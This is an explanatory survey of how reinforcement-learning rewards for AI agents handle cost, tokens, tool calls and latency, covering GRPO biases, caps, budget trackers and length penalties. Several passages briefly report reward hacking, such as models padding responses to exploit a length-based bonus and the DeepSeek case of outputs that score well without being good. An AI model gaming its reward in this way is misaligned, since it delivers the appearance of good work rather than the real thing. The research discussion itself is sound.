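# Cost, speed and token use in the rewards that train AI agents

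## What a task-success reward measures and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and reading their results. Agents can repair software, search the web to answer a question, or operate a computer by clicking and typing. Developers increasingly train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm changes the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, often depends only on whether the agent completed the task. In that case, the agent gets the same reward whether it finished in one minute with four tool calls or in an hour with sixty.

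Researchers disagree about how to handle the resource use that a task-success reward leaves out. Some would leave the reward alone and limit resource use by other means. Others add a cost term, which is any part of the reward that falls as the agent uses more tokens, tool calls, turns or time. A length penalty is a cost term that counts tokens written. Others train agents to respect a budget, which is a stated limit on one of these resources for one task, or to follow an effort level, which is a setting such as low or high that lets a user tell a single model how much work to do. Still others would base the penalty for effort on what users turn out to want.

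### The attempt and the check

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one, and providers usually bill by the token. An agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes text, often reasoning followed by a tool call, and then receives a reply from the tool or a user. A tool call is one request to an outside program, such as a search, a file read or a test run. The harness is the software around the model that runs the tools, manages what the model sees and can stop it. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task during training. Latency is how long a user waits for the result.

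A task-success reward is 1 if the final result passes a check and 0 if it does not. For software tasks, the check is usually a set of tests. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes taking a bug fix already merged on GitHub, restoring the code to its state before the fix, and writing a script that fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code. The agent earns the reward if the script passes after it has finished. For questions with a known answer, the check is simpler. In *PRIOR* (2026), a study of models that can zoom into images and run code, a model may make up to eight tool calls per attempt, and the reward depends only on the final answer.

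*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) defines reward and cost separately. For a rollout ζ, the reward R(ζ) is 0 or 1. The cost C(ζ) is a sum over turns, where each turn adds 1, the number of tokens the model wrote in it, or the number of calls it executed, depending on the resource being counted. Training on task success alone maximises the average of R, and C is not part of the objective.

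Before adopting task-success rewards, developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes that method's original purpose as making models helpful, harmless and honest, and calls checkable rewards the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents today. Expert review is faithful to what people want but, as *The Verification Horizon* points out, cannot scale to the volume that training needs. Learned reward models scale, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI avoided them for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) because it had seen reward hacking with them, in which the trained model finds outputs that score well without being good, and because retraining the reward models takes compute.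 It kept them for general helpfulness, where no rule can check the answer. For agents, a single reply is also the wrong thing to rate, because a wrong early tool call may become visible only many turns later, and an agent that stops too soon can look fluent while failing. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) therefore argues for optimising whole trajectories.

### Equal credit for unequal work

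The training algorithm most often paired with such rewards is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needed a second network of about the same size as the model to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts with each other. For each task it samples a group of rollouts, scores them all, and computes for each one an advantage:

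advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes every token the model wrote in that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes them all less likely. The advantage is the same for tokens in the decisive search as for those in a fifth reading of the same file.

Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts on one task. Four fail, and four succeed with 4, 9, 20 and 60 tool calls. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so every failure gets an advantage of −1 and every success gets +1, whether it took 4 calls or 60. In many older uses of reinforcement learning, a discount factor makes a later reward worth less than an earlier one, which mildly discourages delay. GRPO with an outcome reward gives each token the full advantage however late the success comes, and Lamb and colleagues also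 state that they do not discount.

If all eight rollouts succeed, the mean reward is 1 and all the advantages are zero. The group then "contributes nothing to the policy gradient", as *Selective Rollout* (2026) puts it, however wasteful some of its rollouts were. Developers often discard such groups and sample others, to avoid spending computation on them. This misses a chance to improve efficiency, because a task the model always solves is the one on which it could most safely learn to do less. GRPO could still compare successes if their rewards differed. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes a GRPO set-up, also with groups of eight, in which long successes earn somewhat less than short ones. In that set-up, the model can learn from a group in which every rollout succeeds, but not from one in which every rollout fails, because all the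 rewards are then zero.

### Why the omission pushes use upward

A reward that ignores cost still affects cost if extra work changes the chance of success. If fifty more calls raise that chance from 0.80 to 0.81, the expected reward rises by 0.01 with no deduction for the calls, so training favours the longer way of working. If the reward also subtracts a price p for each call, in units where a completed task is worth 1, the fifty calls raise the expected reward only if 50p is less than 0.01, which means p must be below 0.0002. For a user who values the finished task at ten dollars, the break-even price is a fifth of a cent per call.

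Let s(n) be the chance of success with n calls. Training on success alone pushes toward the n at which s is highest, while training with a penalty of p per call pushes toward the n at which one more call raises s by just p. As long as s is still rising, even slowly, training on success alone favors more calls than training with the penalty does. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) judged 68% of the calls in a sample of agent trajectories removable. They say that rewarding only final correctness "makes extra exploration rational".

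The push can be weak. A gain of one percentage point can't be detected in a single group of eight rollouts, only over thousands of them. By the same argument, there is no upward push where s is flat, so the agent keeps the habits it had. The push is downward where s falls, for instance because irrelevant results crowd the context or because the harness cuts off long attempts.

DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and correct format. As training went on, the model's responses grew longer and its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the developers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens partway through, performance and length both jumped. One would expect this if extra tokens were still leading to more correct answers and the old limit had been preventing some of them. However, R1-Zero wrote single answers without using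 tools.

The most dramatic case for agents is in *ASTRA* (2026), which trains tool-using models on jobs with several required sub-tasks. In one run, the reward was the share of sub-tasks the agent solved, with no penalty for tool calls. The number of turns per rollout "exploded" until training collapsed, meaning that the model fell into a degenerate habit of making more and more calls. Training was stable in another run where the reward also fell with the number of calls. Since only the reward differed between the runs, this is fairly direct evidence that the reward caused the collapse. However, the reward gave partial credit, which may have encouraged extra calls more than a strict pass-or-fail reward would.

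Use also fell in two other projects. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained agents to operate a computer under a fixed step limit, with no reward for efficiency, and found trajectories 33–45% shorter at matched performance. The paper attributes this to the limit, because attempts that ran out of steps scored lower than attempts that finished, so training favoured the ones that finished. The agents learned to pack several actions into one turn, going from about one call per turn to between 1.4 and 1.9. If the 33% reduction goes with 1.4 calls per turn and the 45% reduction with 1.9, the agents took fewer turns but made about as many calls in total. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) trained a medical search agent under a limit on tool calls. During training, the average number of calls behind a correct answer fell from 28.09 to 24.01 on one web-browsing benchmark and from 40.03 to 37.12 on another, while the reward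 rose. A limit that agents actually reach works as a crude penalty on use, since calls within the limit don't reduce the reward but an attempt that needs more loses all of it.

### A separate bias toward long failures

GRPO in its original form can also lengthen output in a second way, even if extra work never helps. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced this to a normalising step. Before averaging over the group, GRPO averages over the tokens within each response, dividing by the response's length. If a failed response has an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.001 when the response is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.0001 when it is 10,000 tokens long. Because the penalty per token shrinks with length, training favours long wrong answers over short ones. Among correct answers, the same division gives short ones the stronger push per token.

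Their correction, which they call Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), replaces the response's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, which gave extra weight to tasks that the model almost always or almost never solved. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each algorithm on school competition mathematics, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses lengthened under both algorithms as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept lengthening after the improvement in reward had slowed. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists a gradual rise in response length without a change in accuracy as the symptom to watch for.

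Some of the growth in length that people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning was therefore probably an artefact, though it is hard to say how much. The bias is present in the formula that *DeepSeekMath* gives for GRPO, and Liu and colleagues found an equivalent in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they inspected. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, however, so it does not show whether the bias affected R1-Zero. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO, the corrected version, accepts noisier updates in exchange for less bias. Lamb and colleagues adopted it for agents because the old normalisers can encourage longer failed rollouts.

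Dr. GRPO does not make an agent economical, because it optimizes the reward as written, and that reward does not include cost. The original formula gave the four successes in the example above equal advantages, but it spread the sixty-call rollout's +1 over many more tokens, which favored the shorter successes. Dr. GRPO removes this unintended bias along with the weaker penalty on long failures.

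### How the cost of calls compounds

An agent that makes sixty tool calls costs far more than fifteen times as much to run as one that makes four, because each result stays in the context (the text the model receives as input) and the model processes it again on every later turn.

Take an agent that makes ten calls in sequence, each returning 2,000 tokens, and then a final turn in which it answers. On the first turn it has no results to read. On the second it reads 2,000 tokens, on the third 4,000, and on the answering turn all 20,000. The sum is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10), or 110,000 tokens. With twenty calls it is 420,000. For n calls the total is 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of n, and this leaves out the instructions and the model's own writing, which it also re-reads. Applied to the four successful rollouts from before:

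| Tool calls | Reward | GRPO advantage | Result tokens read over the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | +1 | 20,000 |
| 9 | 1 | +1 | 90,000 |
| 20 | 1 | +1 | 420,000 |
| 60 | 1 | +1 | 3,660,000 |

Caching slows this growth in cost. Each request in a conversation normally repeats the previous one and adds something at the end, so a provider can store the intermediate computation for the shared beginning and process only the new part. Each result then incurs the full cost once (20,000 tokens for ten calls, 40,000 for twenty) and a reduced cost each time it is re-read (90,000 and 380,000 tokens). If, for illustration, a re-read token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one, ten calls cost the equivalent of 29,000 fresh tokens and twenty calls 78,000. Doubling the calls then multiplies the cost by 2.7, compared with 3.8 without a cache. The cost still has a quadratic part, though a smaller one,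 and that part grows again if the harness edits earlier text, for example by deleting old results to save room, because the provider must then reprocess everything after the edit.

Token use and waiting time depend on whether an agent makes its calls together or one at a time, as well as on how many it makes. An agent that can issue its ten calls together in one turn reads the results once, 20,000 tokens in all, and the user waits only as long as the slowest call takes. A task-success reward gives no credit for saving those tokens or that time. According to *Forge* (2026), MiniMax's account of how it trained its M2.5 model, standard objectives measure correctness but not clock time, and so produce agents that are "functionally correct but practically sluggish". *Forge* calls this problem "latency-agnostic optimization".

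### The general result on omitted attributes

Leaving cost out of a reward is one example of optimising an objective that includes only some of the things a person cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this wider problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and giving up a little of one attribute always allows a little more of another. A machine receives a fixed objective that rises with J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and keeps changing the world to increase that objective.

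Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value there. The proof is that if an unmentioned attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the room this creates to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

This alone need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. But by the second theorem, optimisation will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The second is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, compactness means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. It typically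 comes from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the second condition holds if, among other things, the value of another unit of each attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows. In their example of a content recommender, the person's utility rises at first and later falls.

To apply this to agents, let the mentioned attribute be the chance of success and an unmentioned one be thrift, meaning fewer calls, tokens or seconds. Compactness is then a reasonable assumption, because the chance of success cannot exceed 1 and, with any fixed penalty per call, there is a number of calls beyond which no success rate can make up for the penalty. The other assumptions fit less well. The trade-off requires that more calls always increase the chance of success at least a little. If success levels off at thirty calls, the one-step proof fails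 there, and the agent has no reason to go from thirty calls to sixty or from sixty back to thirty. Nearly all real training also limits calls or tokens, which limits how far thrift can fall. With the eight-call cap in *PRIOR*, the worst outcome is that the agent makes eight calls where fewer would have done, which is wasteful but hardly ruinous. The theorem also describes an optimiser that eventually reaches the best score available, whereas training starts from a model with existing tendencies and stops after a finite number of updates. The result therefore shows that a success-only reward pushes agents toward less thrift as long as extra work helps, but it gives little indication of how far a given training run will go.

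Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems hold for any objective that leaves out at least one attribute. A reward that adds a penalty for tokens but omits waiting time is therefore still incomplete, and an agent trained on it can improve its score by making the user wait. They also prove that two changes to the model avoid the resulting loss. One is to hold the unmentioned attributes fixed while the machine optimises the rest, which is roughly what fixed limits on calls, tokens and time would do for an agent. The other is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals as the trade-offs change, which is guaranteed to work only if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the revisions to keep up.

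## The case for rewarding success alone and controlling cost elsewhere

Many developers train the agent on task success and hold down its cost with limits, cheaper models and better harnesses. This follows one remedy from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which is to hold constant the attributes that the objective leaves out. On this view, training should shape only how well the agent works, and developers should decide separately how much it may spend.

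### Why keep cost out of the reward

Developers can test the success checks they build. Poolside, a company that makes coding models, turned about 236,000 code changes from public repositories into candidate tasks, according to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). It kept a task only if the original author's solution passed the tests and an empty solution failed them. After further filters, 30,000 to 60,000 tasks remained.

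Nothing comparable exists for the penalty on a tool call. Suppose a completed task earns a reward of 1 and each call subtracts 0.01. If a task takes thirty calls and the agent solves it 60% of the time, trying earns 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 on average. If a harder task takes sixty calls and the agent solves it 20% of the time, trying earns 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the best policy under that reward is to stop at once, even if the user wanted the attempt. The penalty would have to be below 0.0033 per call to make the attempt worthwhile. The right penalty depends on who is waiting and what the answer is worth to them, which the developer doesn't know during training. Even a good guess goes out of date as token prices fall.

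A modest cost term can require designers to guess several values. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), a coding agent gets a pass-or-fail reward plus two penalties per turn. The length penalty reaches −0.5 when the agent writes more than 2,048 tokens in the turn, and a tool error subtracts 0.5. A further rule keeps the sum of the two penalties between −0.25 and 0.25.

An agent can also improve its score on an added reward term without doing the task any better. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reproduced a reward that added a response's length, as a share of the maximum, to its score for correctness. If a correct answer counts as 1, a wrong answer of maximum length scores as much as a very short correct one. Responses grew so fast that by training step 54 the model exceeded its length limit 52.9% of the time. A term that penalizes length can instead encourage the agent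 to do too little. *HIPIF* (2026) limits its penalties to steps that the environment's feedback clearly marks as errors, partly to reduce this risk. In *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), adding a second model's rating of the reasoning to the outcome reward lowered the average score from 57.58 to 56.29. The drop is small and the added term measured coherence, so the result is weak evidence about cost penalties.

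Rewarding success alone leaves a model free to explore, which matters because nobody knows in advance which kind of work will turn out to be useful. Si, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, trained a model of 4 billion parameters to control simulated robots by writing short Python programs, with task success as the only reward. Before training, the model typically wrote nine programs per turn, before seeing the result of the first. After training, it wrote one program and read the result before writing the next. On tasks outside the training set, its average number of turns rose from 9.4 to 21.1, the number of programs fell from 89.4 to 21.0, and its success rate rose from 18.8% to 44.1%. A penalty per turn would have discouraged this change, while a penalty per program would have encouraged it, and a developer could hardly have known beforehand which to choose.

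Success-only training also keeps options open. A developer can change a limit in the harness in minutes, but undoing a habit that a cost term has trained into the model takes another training run. (The developers of Kimi K2.5 took a middle way and faded their auxiliary rewards out during training.)

### The Laguna reward and its penalty on too little work

Poolside's two models, Laguna M.1 and the smaller Laguna XS.2, date from May 2026, and their reward is close to pure task success. When a rollout ends, a program runs these checks in order, and the first one that the rollout fails sets the reward:

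1. A malformed tool call or a formatting violation gives −0.1, applied only to the last turn.
2. Stopping before a minimum number of tool calls, n_min, gives −0.1.
3. Running out of time or turns gives 0.
4. The task check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

The task check is the only source of positive reward. It runs the repository's own tests for software tasks, inspects the final state of the machine for command-line tasks, and compares the number with the known answer for mathematics. A tool call that leads to an error adds a penalty of 0.05 to the tokens of that turn alone. Within the limits, the scheme does not reduce the reward for a success because it took longer.

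The advantage calculation doesn't penalize long successes either. Poolside takes each rollout's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in its group, weighted by how many tokens the model wrote in each. The earlier group had four failures and four successes, and the successes took 4, 9, 20 and 60 calls. If tokens are proportional to calls and each failure took 20 calls, the 4-call success gets an advantage of 0.47 and the 60-call success gets 0.71, because leaving out a long success lowers the average of the rest. Leaving out a long failure raises that average, so long failures get a more negative advantage.

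A pure success reward gives 0 both to an agent that gives up after one call and to one that works for an hour and fails. Giving up even has a benefit under Poolside's scheme, since an agent that makes no calls cannot make a faulty one. Poolside penalises agents that work less than a minimum, n_min, which it says it tuned to suppress attempts that "give up" before verifying the solution. Suppose none of the eight rollouts in a group succeeds and two quit early. Without the minimum, all the advantages are zero. With it, and ignoring the length weights, the two that quit get −0.086 and the others get +0.029, so training favours persistence even before the first success.

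The results of Si and colleagues suggest that the worry is real. Their reward had no such penalty, and the share of episodes the model abandoned without success rose from 6.9% before training to 25.2% after. Some of those episodes would otherwise have failed by running out of budget, so the increase overstates the harm.

Poolside's program applies its minimum before the task check, so a correct repair in fewer than n_min calls earns −0.1. This penalises too few calls instead of too many, and it can teach the agent to waste calls on easy tasks. Poolside reduces this risk by dropping tasks that the initial model always solved. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, avoids the problem by penalising idleness, looping and hitting the cap only in unsuccessful attempts, though it penalises repeated searches even when the answer is right.

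### Savings outside the reward

The simplest saving comes from managing the context. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one behind Dr. GRPO) ran web-search agents in a harness that deleted every tool result except the latest. In the earlier example of ten calls returning 2,000 tokens each, this cuts the total tool-result tokens the model reads from 110,000 to 20,000. The agent loses anything in a deleted result that it did not write down first.

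Routing sends a task to a cheap model first and to an expensive one only if the cheap one fails. If the cheap attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, and the expensive one costs C, routing saves money when c is less than qC. Routing requires a way to recognise failure, and users rarely have the hidden tests that developers use in training. A cheaper model may also work longer. Liu and colleagues found that, when allowed up to 100 searches, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 29.9 per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro made 14.2. Flash was also right less often.

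A stopping rule ends the work once the answer looks good enough. Liu and colleagues built a harness in which the model checks each proposed answer against the conditions in the question, then accepts it, investigates further or changes its approach. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of web questions that require persistent searching, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 18.7% accuracy when it stopped at the first verified answer and 24.6% when it used the remaining budget for fresh attempts. The stopping rule therefore saved calls but lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points.

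Distillation trains one model to imitate others, usually so that a small model can do a large one's work. The 35-billion-parameter agent in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* first imitated about 100,000 trajectories, including search sessions that its developers collected from strong models. The developers then trained specialists for separate domains and merged their skills into a single model, which they report beats models of about a trillion parameters on five benchmarks. A smaller model costs less per token, but the trajectories averaged 45,000 tokens, so the student presumably learned to work at similar length as it learned the skill. The training also didn't ignore cost entirely, because the reward for the search specialist penalized long searches.

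The most striking of these measures is letting the agent call its tools from code. In ordinary tool calling, an agent that needs a result before it can act again must take another turn, and the result stays in its context. If the agent can write a program instead, the program can call several tools, check the results, retry, and return only what the agent asked to see.

In their main experiment, Si and colleagues compared the two arrangements using the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the same robot functions. Each agent attempted each of 140 simulated tasks in five variants, for a total of 700 attempts. Each attempt had a limit of two hours and 40 turns (100 turns for composite tasks). The token figures are averages over the attempts that both agents solved.

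| Benchmark | Success, tool calling | Success, code | Input tokens, tool calling | Input tokens, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | 83.0% | 94.0% | 1,230,000 | 273,000 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 60.0% | 69.2% | 415,000 | 245,000 |
| RoboCasa365, atomic tasks | 78.9% | 86.7% | 261,000 | 171,000 |
| RoboCasa365, composite tasks | 34.4% | 39.4% | 1,220,000 | 603,000 |
| All | 63.1% | 71.7% | 788,000 | 276,000 |

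Turns fell by 49%, input tokens by 65%, and the estimated cost of a solved task from $1.63 to $0.74. The model's weights and training objective stayed the same, so the study is good evidence that changing an agent's harness can make it both cheaper and more successful. Only the code agent solved 96 of the tasks, and only the tool-calling agent solved another 36. The tool-calling agent ran out of turns on 52 of the 96, which suggests that much of the gain in success came from fitting more work into the same turn limit.

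The average savings don't apply equally to all tasks. When failed attempts are included, the two agents cost about the same on the atomic tasks, where a single robot function often completes most of the task. Trimming the context without changing how the agent acts also worked poorly. When the tool-calling agent received camera images only on request, its success rate on LIBERO-PRO fell from 83.0% to 68.5%, and it saved no tokens on the tasks that all the versions solved. Each agent attempted each task only once, in simulation.

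### A training cap is also a price

The obvious objection is that nearly everyone who trains on success alone also caps the length of rollouts, and a cap that agents reach is itself a crude cost term, as with *CUA-Gym* and *QuarkMedSearch*. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes such a cap as a formula, where τ is the longest answer allowed:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct and its length is at most τ, and 0 otherwise

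*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) likewise treats truncation, or cutting off responses at a cap, as a special case of a length reward. It describes ThinkPrune, a method that shortens a model's reasoning by lowering the cap from 4,096 tokens to 3,072 and then 2,048. *DLER* (2025), however, found that truncation made rewards more variable and that accuracy fell under GRPO, but held steady when the researchers normalised rewards over the whole batch instead of within each group.

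Developers can try to make the cap neutral by leaving cut-off rollouts out of the update. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) discards very long failures because the mistake could be anywhere in them, and *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) keeps cut-off rollouts in the group average but doesn't train on their tokens. Without a penalty for overrunning, however, the agent has less reason to finish. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the cap initially cut off about 40% of responses. Masking them made responses shorten more slowly, and one variant raised the share that hit the cap. In *EasyPPO* (2026), leaving cut-off rollouts out of the training of both PPO networks drove that share close to 100%. These results indicate that the cap had been acting as a penalty on length.

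Masking seems to help mainly when the cap is too short. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that masking improved mathematics training at a cap of 8,000 tokens, where penalising so many unfinished answers added noise, but harmed training at 32,000. In the failed run that *What Broke & Why* describes, masking removed most of the batch and left the model with too little to learn from. Lengthening the cap fixed this. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, sets an explicit reward of 0.5 for an attempt that solves the task but hits a limit.

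A defender of rewarding success alone can accept these points and set the cap high. A limit that few attempts reach puts little pressure on the model to economize, and a developer can base it on the computing power available without deciding what a call is worth to a user. This answers the objection only for loose caps. Si and colleagues trained their small model under a cap of 24 programs, while the untrained model wrote 89 per episode on the unseen tasks, so the cap may be part of the reason the model learned to write fewer.

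### Caps the agent never trained under

An agent trained under a loose cap may plan a long piece of work and be cut off halfway when a user sets a tighter one. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of having the harness change the cap on existing models, and of also having it tell the model how much is left. Their Budget Tracker, which requires no training, gives the model some advice at the start on how to use its tool calls, then adds a short note after every tool result with the number used and remaining.

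The table shows their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp and Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. On BrowseComp, the cap applied separately to searches and page reads.

| Task | Cap on calls | Budget Tracker | Success | Calls made | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10 | no | 10.3% | 8.5 | 5.2¢ |
| Web search | 30 | no | 10.5% | 15.1 | 8.0¢ |
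| Web search | 100 | no | 12.6% | 15.6 | 9.9¢ |
| Web search | 10 | yes | 12.8% | 9.6 | 6.8¢ |
| Software repair | 50 | no | 36.8% | 46.0 | 18.5¢ |
| Software repair | 60 | no | 53.2% | 50.7 | 20.4¢ |
| Software repair | 70 | no | 63.0% | 53.6 | 21.6¢ |
| Software repair | 50 | yes | 55.4% | 45.7 | 18.9¢ |
| Software repair | 70 | yes | 70.0% | 55.1 | 23.3¢ |

For web search, raising the cap tenfold added 2.3 points. The agents mostly stopped on their own, having concluded that they had the answer or were stuck, and at a cap of 50 fewer than 1% of questions used up the allowed calls. With the tracker, a cap of ten calls of each kind did as well as a cap of 100 without it, at 31% lower cost. With the cap held at ten, though, adding the tracker raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents, because the agent used more of its allowed calls. The plateau may also be specific to the models of that time,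 since *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* reports 75.5% for its agent on the same benchmark.

In software repair, the cap did lower success. Raising it by 20 calls increased success by 26 points, although the average agent used fewer than eight of the extra calls. The higher cap therefore probably mattered most to attempts that the lower one had cut off. At a cap of 50, the tracker, a line of text in the harness, raised success from 36.8% to 55.4% with almost the same number of calls, so much of the loss came from agents not knowing where the limit was.

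This is the best, though partial, reply to the objection that use-time caps ruin an agent's work because it never learned to plan within them. An agent that knew it had 50 calls still solved fewer tasks than one that had 70 and didn't know it. Some of that gap will come from tasks that need the extra calls. The rest might close if developers trained agents to obey a stated budget, but that would bring cost back into training.

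## The case for charging for reasoning length

Supporters of putting a length penalty in the reward argue that it can teach a model to leave out the least useful parts of its reasoning, whereas a limit imposed from outside can only cut off the end. In an example from *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model with a limit of 2,000 tokens used 453 of them just to understand the problem and ran out before it found its own mistake. After training with a length limit, the model needed 166 tokens for that stage and reached the right answer in time.

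*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, a model trained with a length penalty solved 85.2% of the problems, while the original model, forced to answer at the same limit, solved 80.1%.

Researchers developed these penalties for models that write a single answer without tools, and nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics.

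### How reasoning grew longer

The problem became visible in early 2025, when developers first published details of training on correctness alone. The responses of DeepSeek's R1-Zero grew longer during training, and *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report the Kimi Team released the same month, describes the same growth. The team acknowledged that the extra length improved performance, but called it "overthinking" and said that it made training and use expensive and that people often didn't like it.

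DeepSeek then passed the habit on to small Qwen models by distilling R1 into them. Hou and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter version averaged 5,560 tokens per answer on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and 15,484 on the 2024 AIME competition. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) asked the 7-billion-parameter version for the sum of 1 and 1, and it wrote more than a page.

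Most of the experiments below start from these two distilled models. DeepSeek trained them only by imitation, so any reinforcement learning tends to change both their accuracy and the length of their reasoning. This makes it easy to credit a length penalty with gains that reinforcement learning would also have produced without it.

### Four penalties from early 2025

*Kimi k1.5* compares the responses to one problem with each other. If the group's shortest response has length min and its longest has length max, each response gets a value

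λ = 0.5 − (length − min) / (max − min)

A correct response receives λ as its length reward. A wrong response receives λ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise. The team multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds the result to the reward for correctness.

Suppose a group's correct answers have 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, and no other response is shorter or longer. Their length rewards are 0.5, 0.125 and −0.5. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets 0, so the model can't earn a bonus by giving up quickly, while a wrong one of 10,000 gets −0.5. (Penalising wrong answers can itself make training unstable.)

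Only relative length counts in this formula. Correct answers of 2,000, 2,003 and 2,008 tokens would receive the same three rewards, so the pressure to shorten doesn't ease when the answers are already close in length. The team also found that the penalty could slow early learning, so they trained without it at first and then switched it on at a constant strength.

The Kimi Team used a length penalty, model merging and other methods to make a version of k1.5 that reasons briefly. It scored slightly lower than the long-reasoning version on MATH-500 (94.6 against 96.2) and much lower on AIME 2024 (60.8 against 77.5). Because the team combined several methods, it is impossible to tell how much of the loss came from the penalty.

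*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, charges only for length near the limit. Its reward for correctness is 1 or −1, and it adds a length term:

- 0, up to 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − length) / 4,096, from there to 20,480 tokens
- −1, beyond 20,480 tokens

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, thus earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. All three answers in the earlier example receive no penalty. The penalty was meant more to stabilize training than to save tokens, since a sudden loss of all reward at the limit can punish sound reasoning for being long. In a run of Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers had already raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36 by leaving cut-off responses out of the update. When they later added the length penalty, the score went from 38 to 41. The competition has only 30 problems, so three points is about one problem, although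 the score averages 32 attempts at each.

Arora and Zanette wanted a penalty that would shorten answers at any length and never make a wrong answer preferable to a right one. Their reward is

reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

The mean and standard deviation come from the correct answers to the same problem. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α, which is below 1, sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.2, the correct answers of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens earn about 0.95, 0.91 and 0.84, and no correct answer earns less than 0.8, however long it is.

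They prove that this penalty does not reduce accuracy in an idealised setting. If the model can learn any distribution over answers, and can give at least one correct answer to every problem, the policy with the highest reward always answers correctly. Finite training leaves a real model well short of that ideal, so the penalty can still reduce accuracy.

Arora and Zanette trained the two distilled models on 3,200 problems for 100 steps, which took about 20 hours on four or eight processors. With α at 0.1, the larger model's answers on MATH-500 shrank from about 4,000 tokens to about 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. With α at 0.2, its answers on AIME 2024 shrank from about 14,000 tokens to about 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2%. The strongest penalty, 0.4, shortened answers so fast that accuracy fell further. Two simpler methods, training the model to imitate its own shortest correct answers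 or to prefer them, did worse than cutting responses off.

Answers also became shorter when the models were trained without a length penalty (α = 0). Arora and Zanette suggest this may be because the distilled models had never had reinforcement learning, or because the training problems were too easy. Compared with this penalty-free training, which is therefore the fairer baseline, an α of 0.2 saved 77% of tokens on GSM8K and 22% on AIME. As one would hope, the saving was larger on GSM8K, where long reasoning is less necessary.

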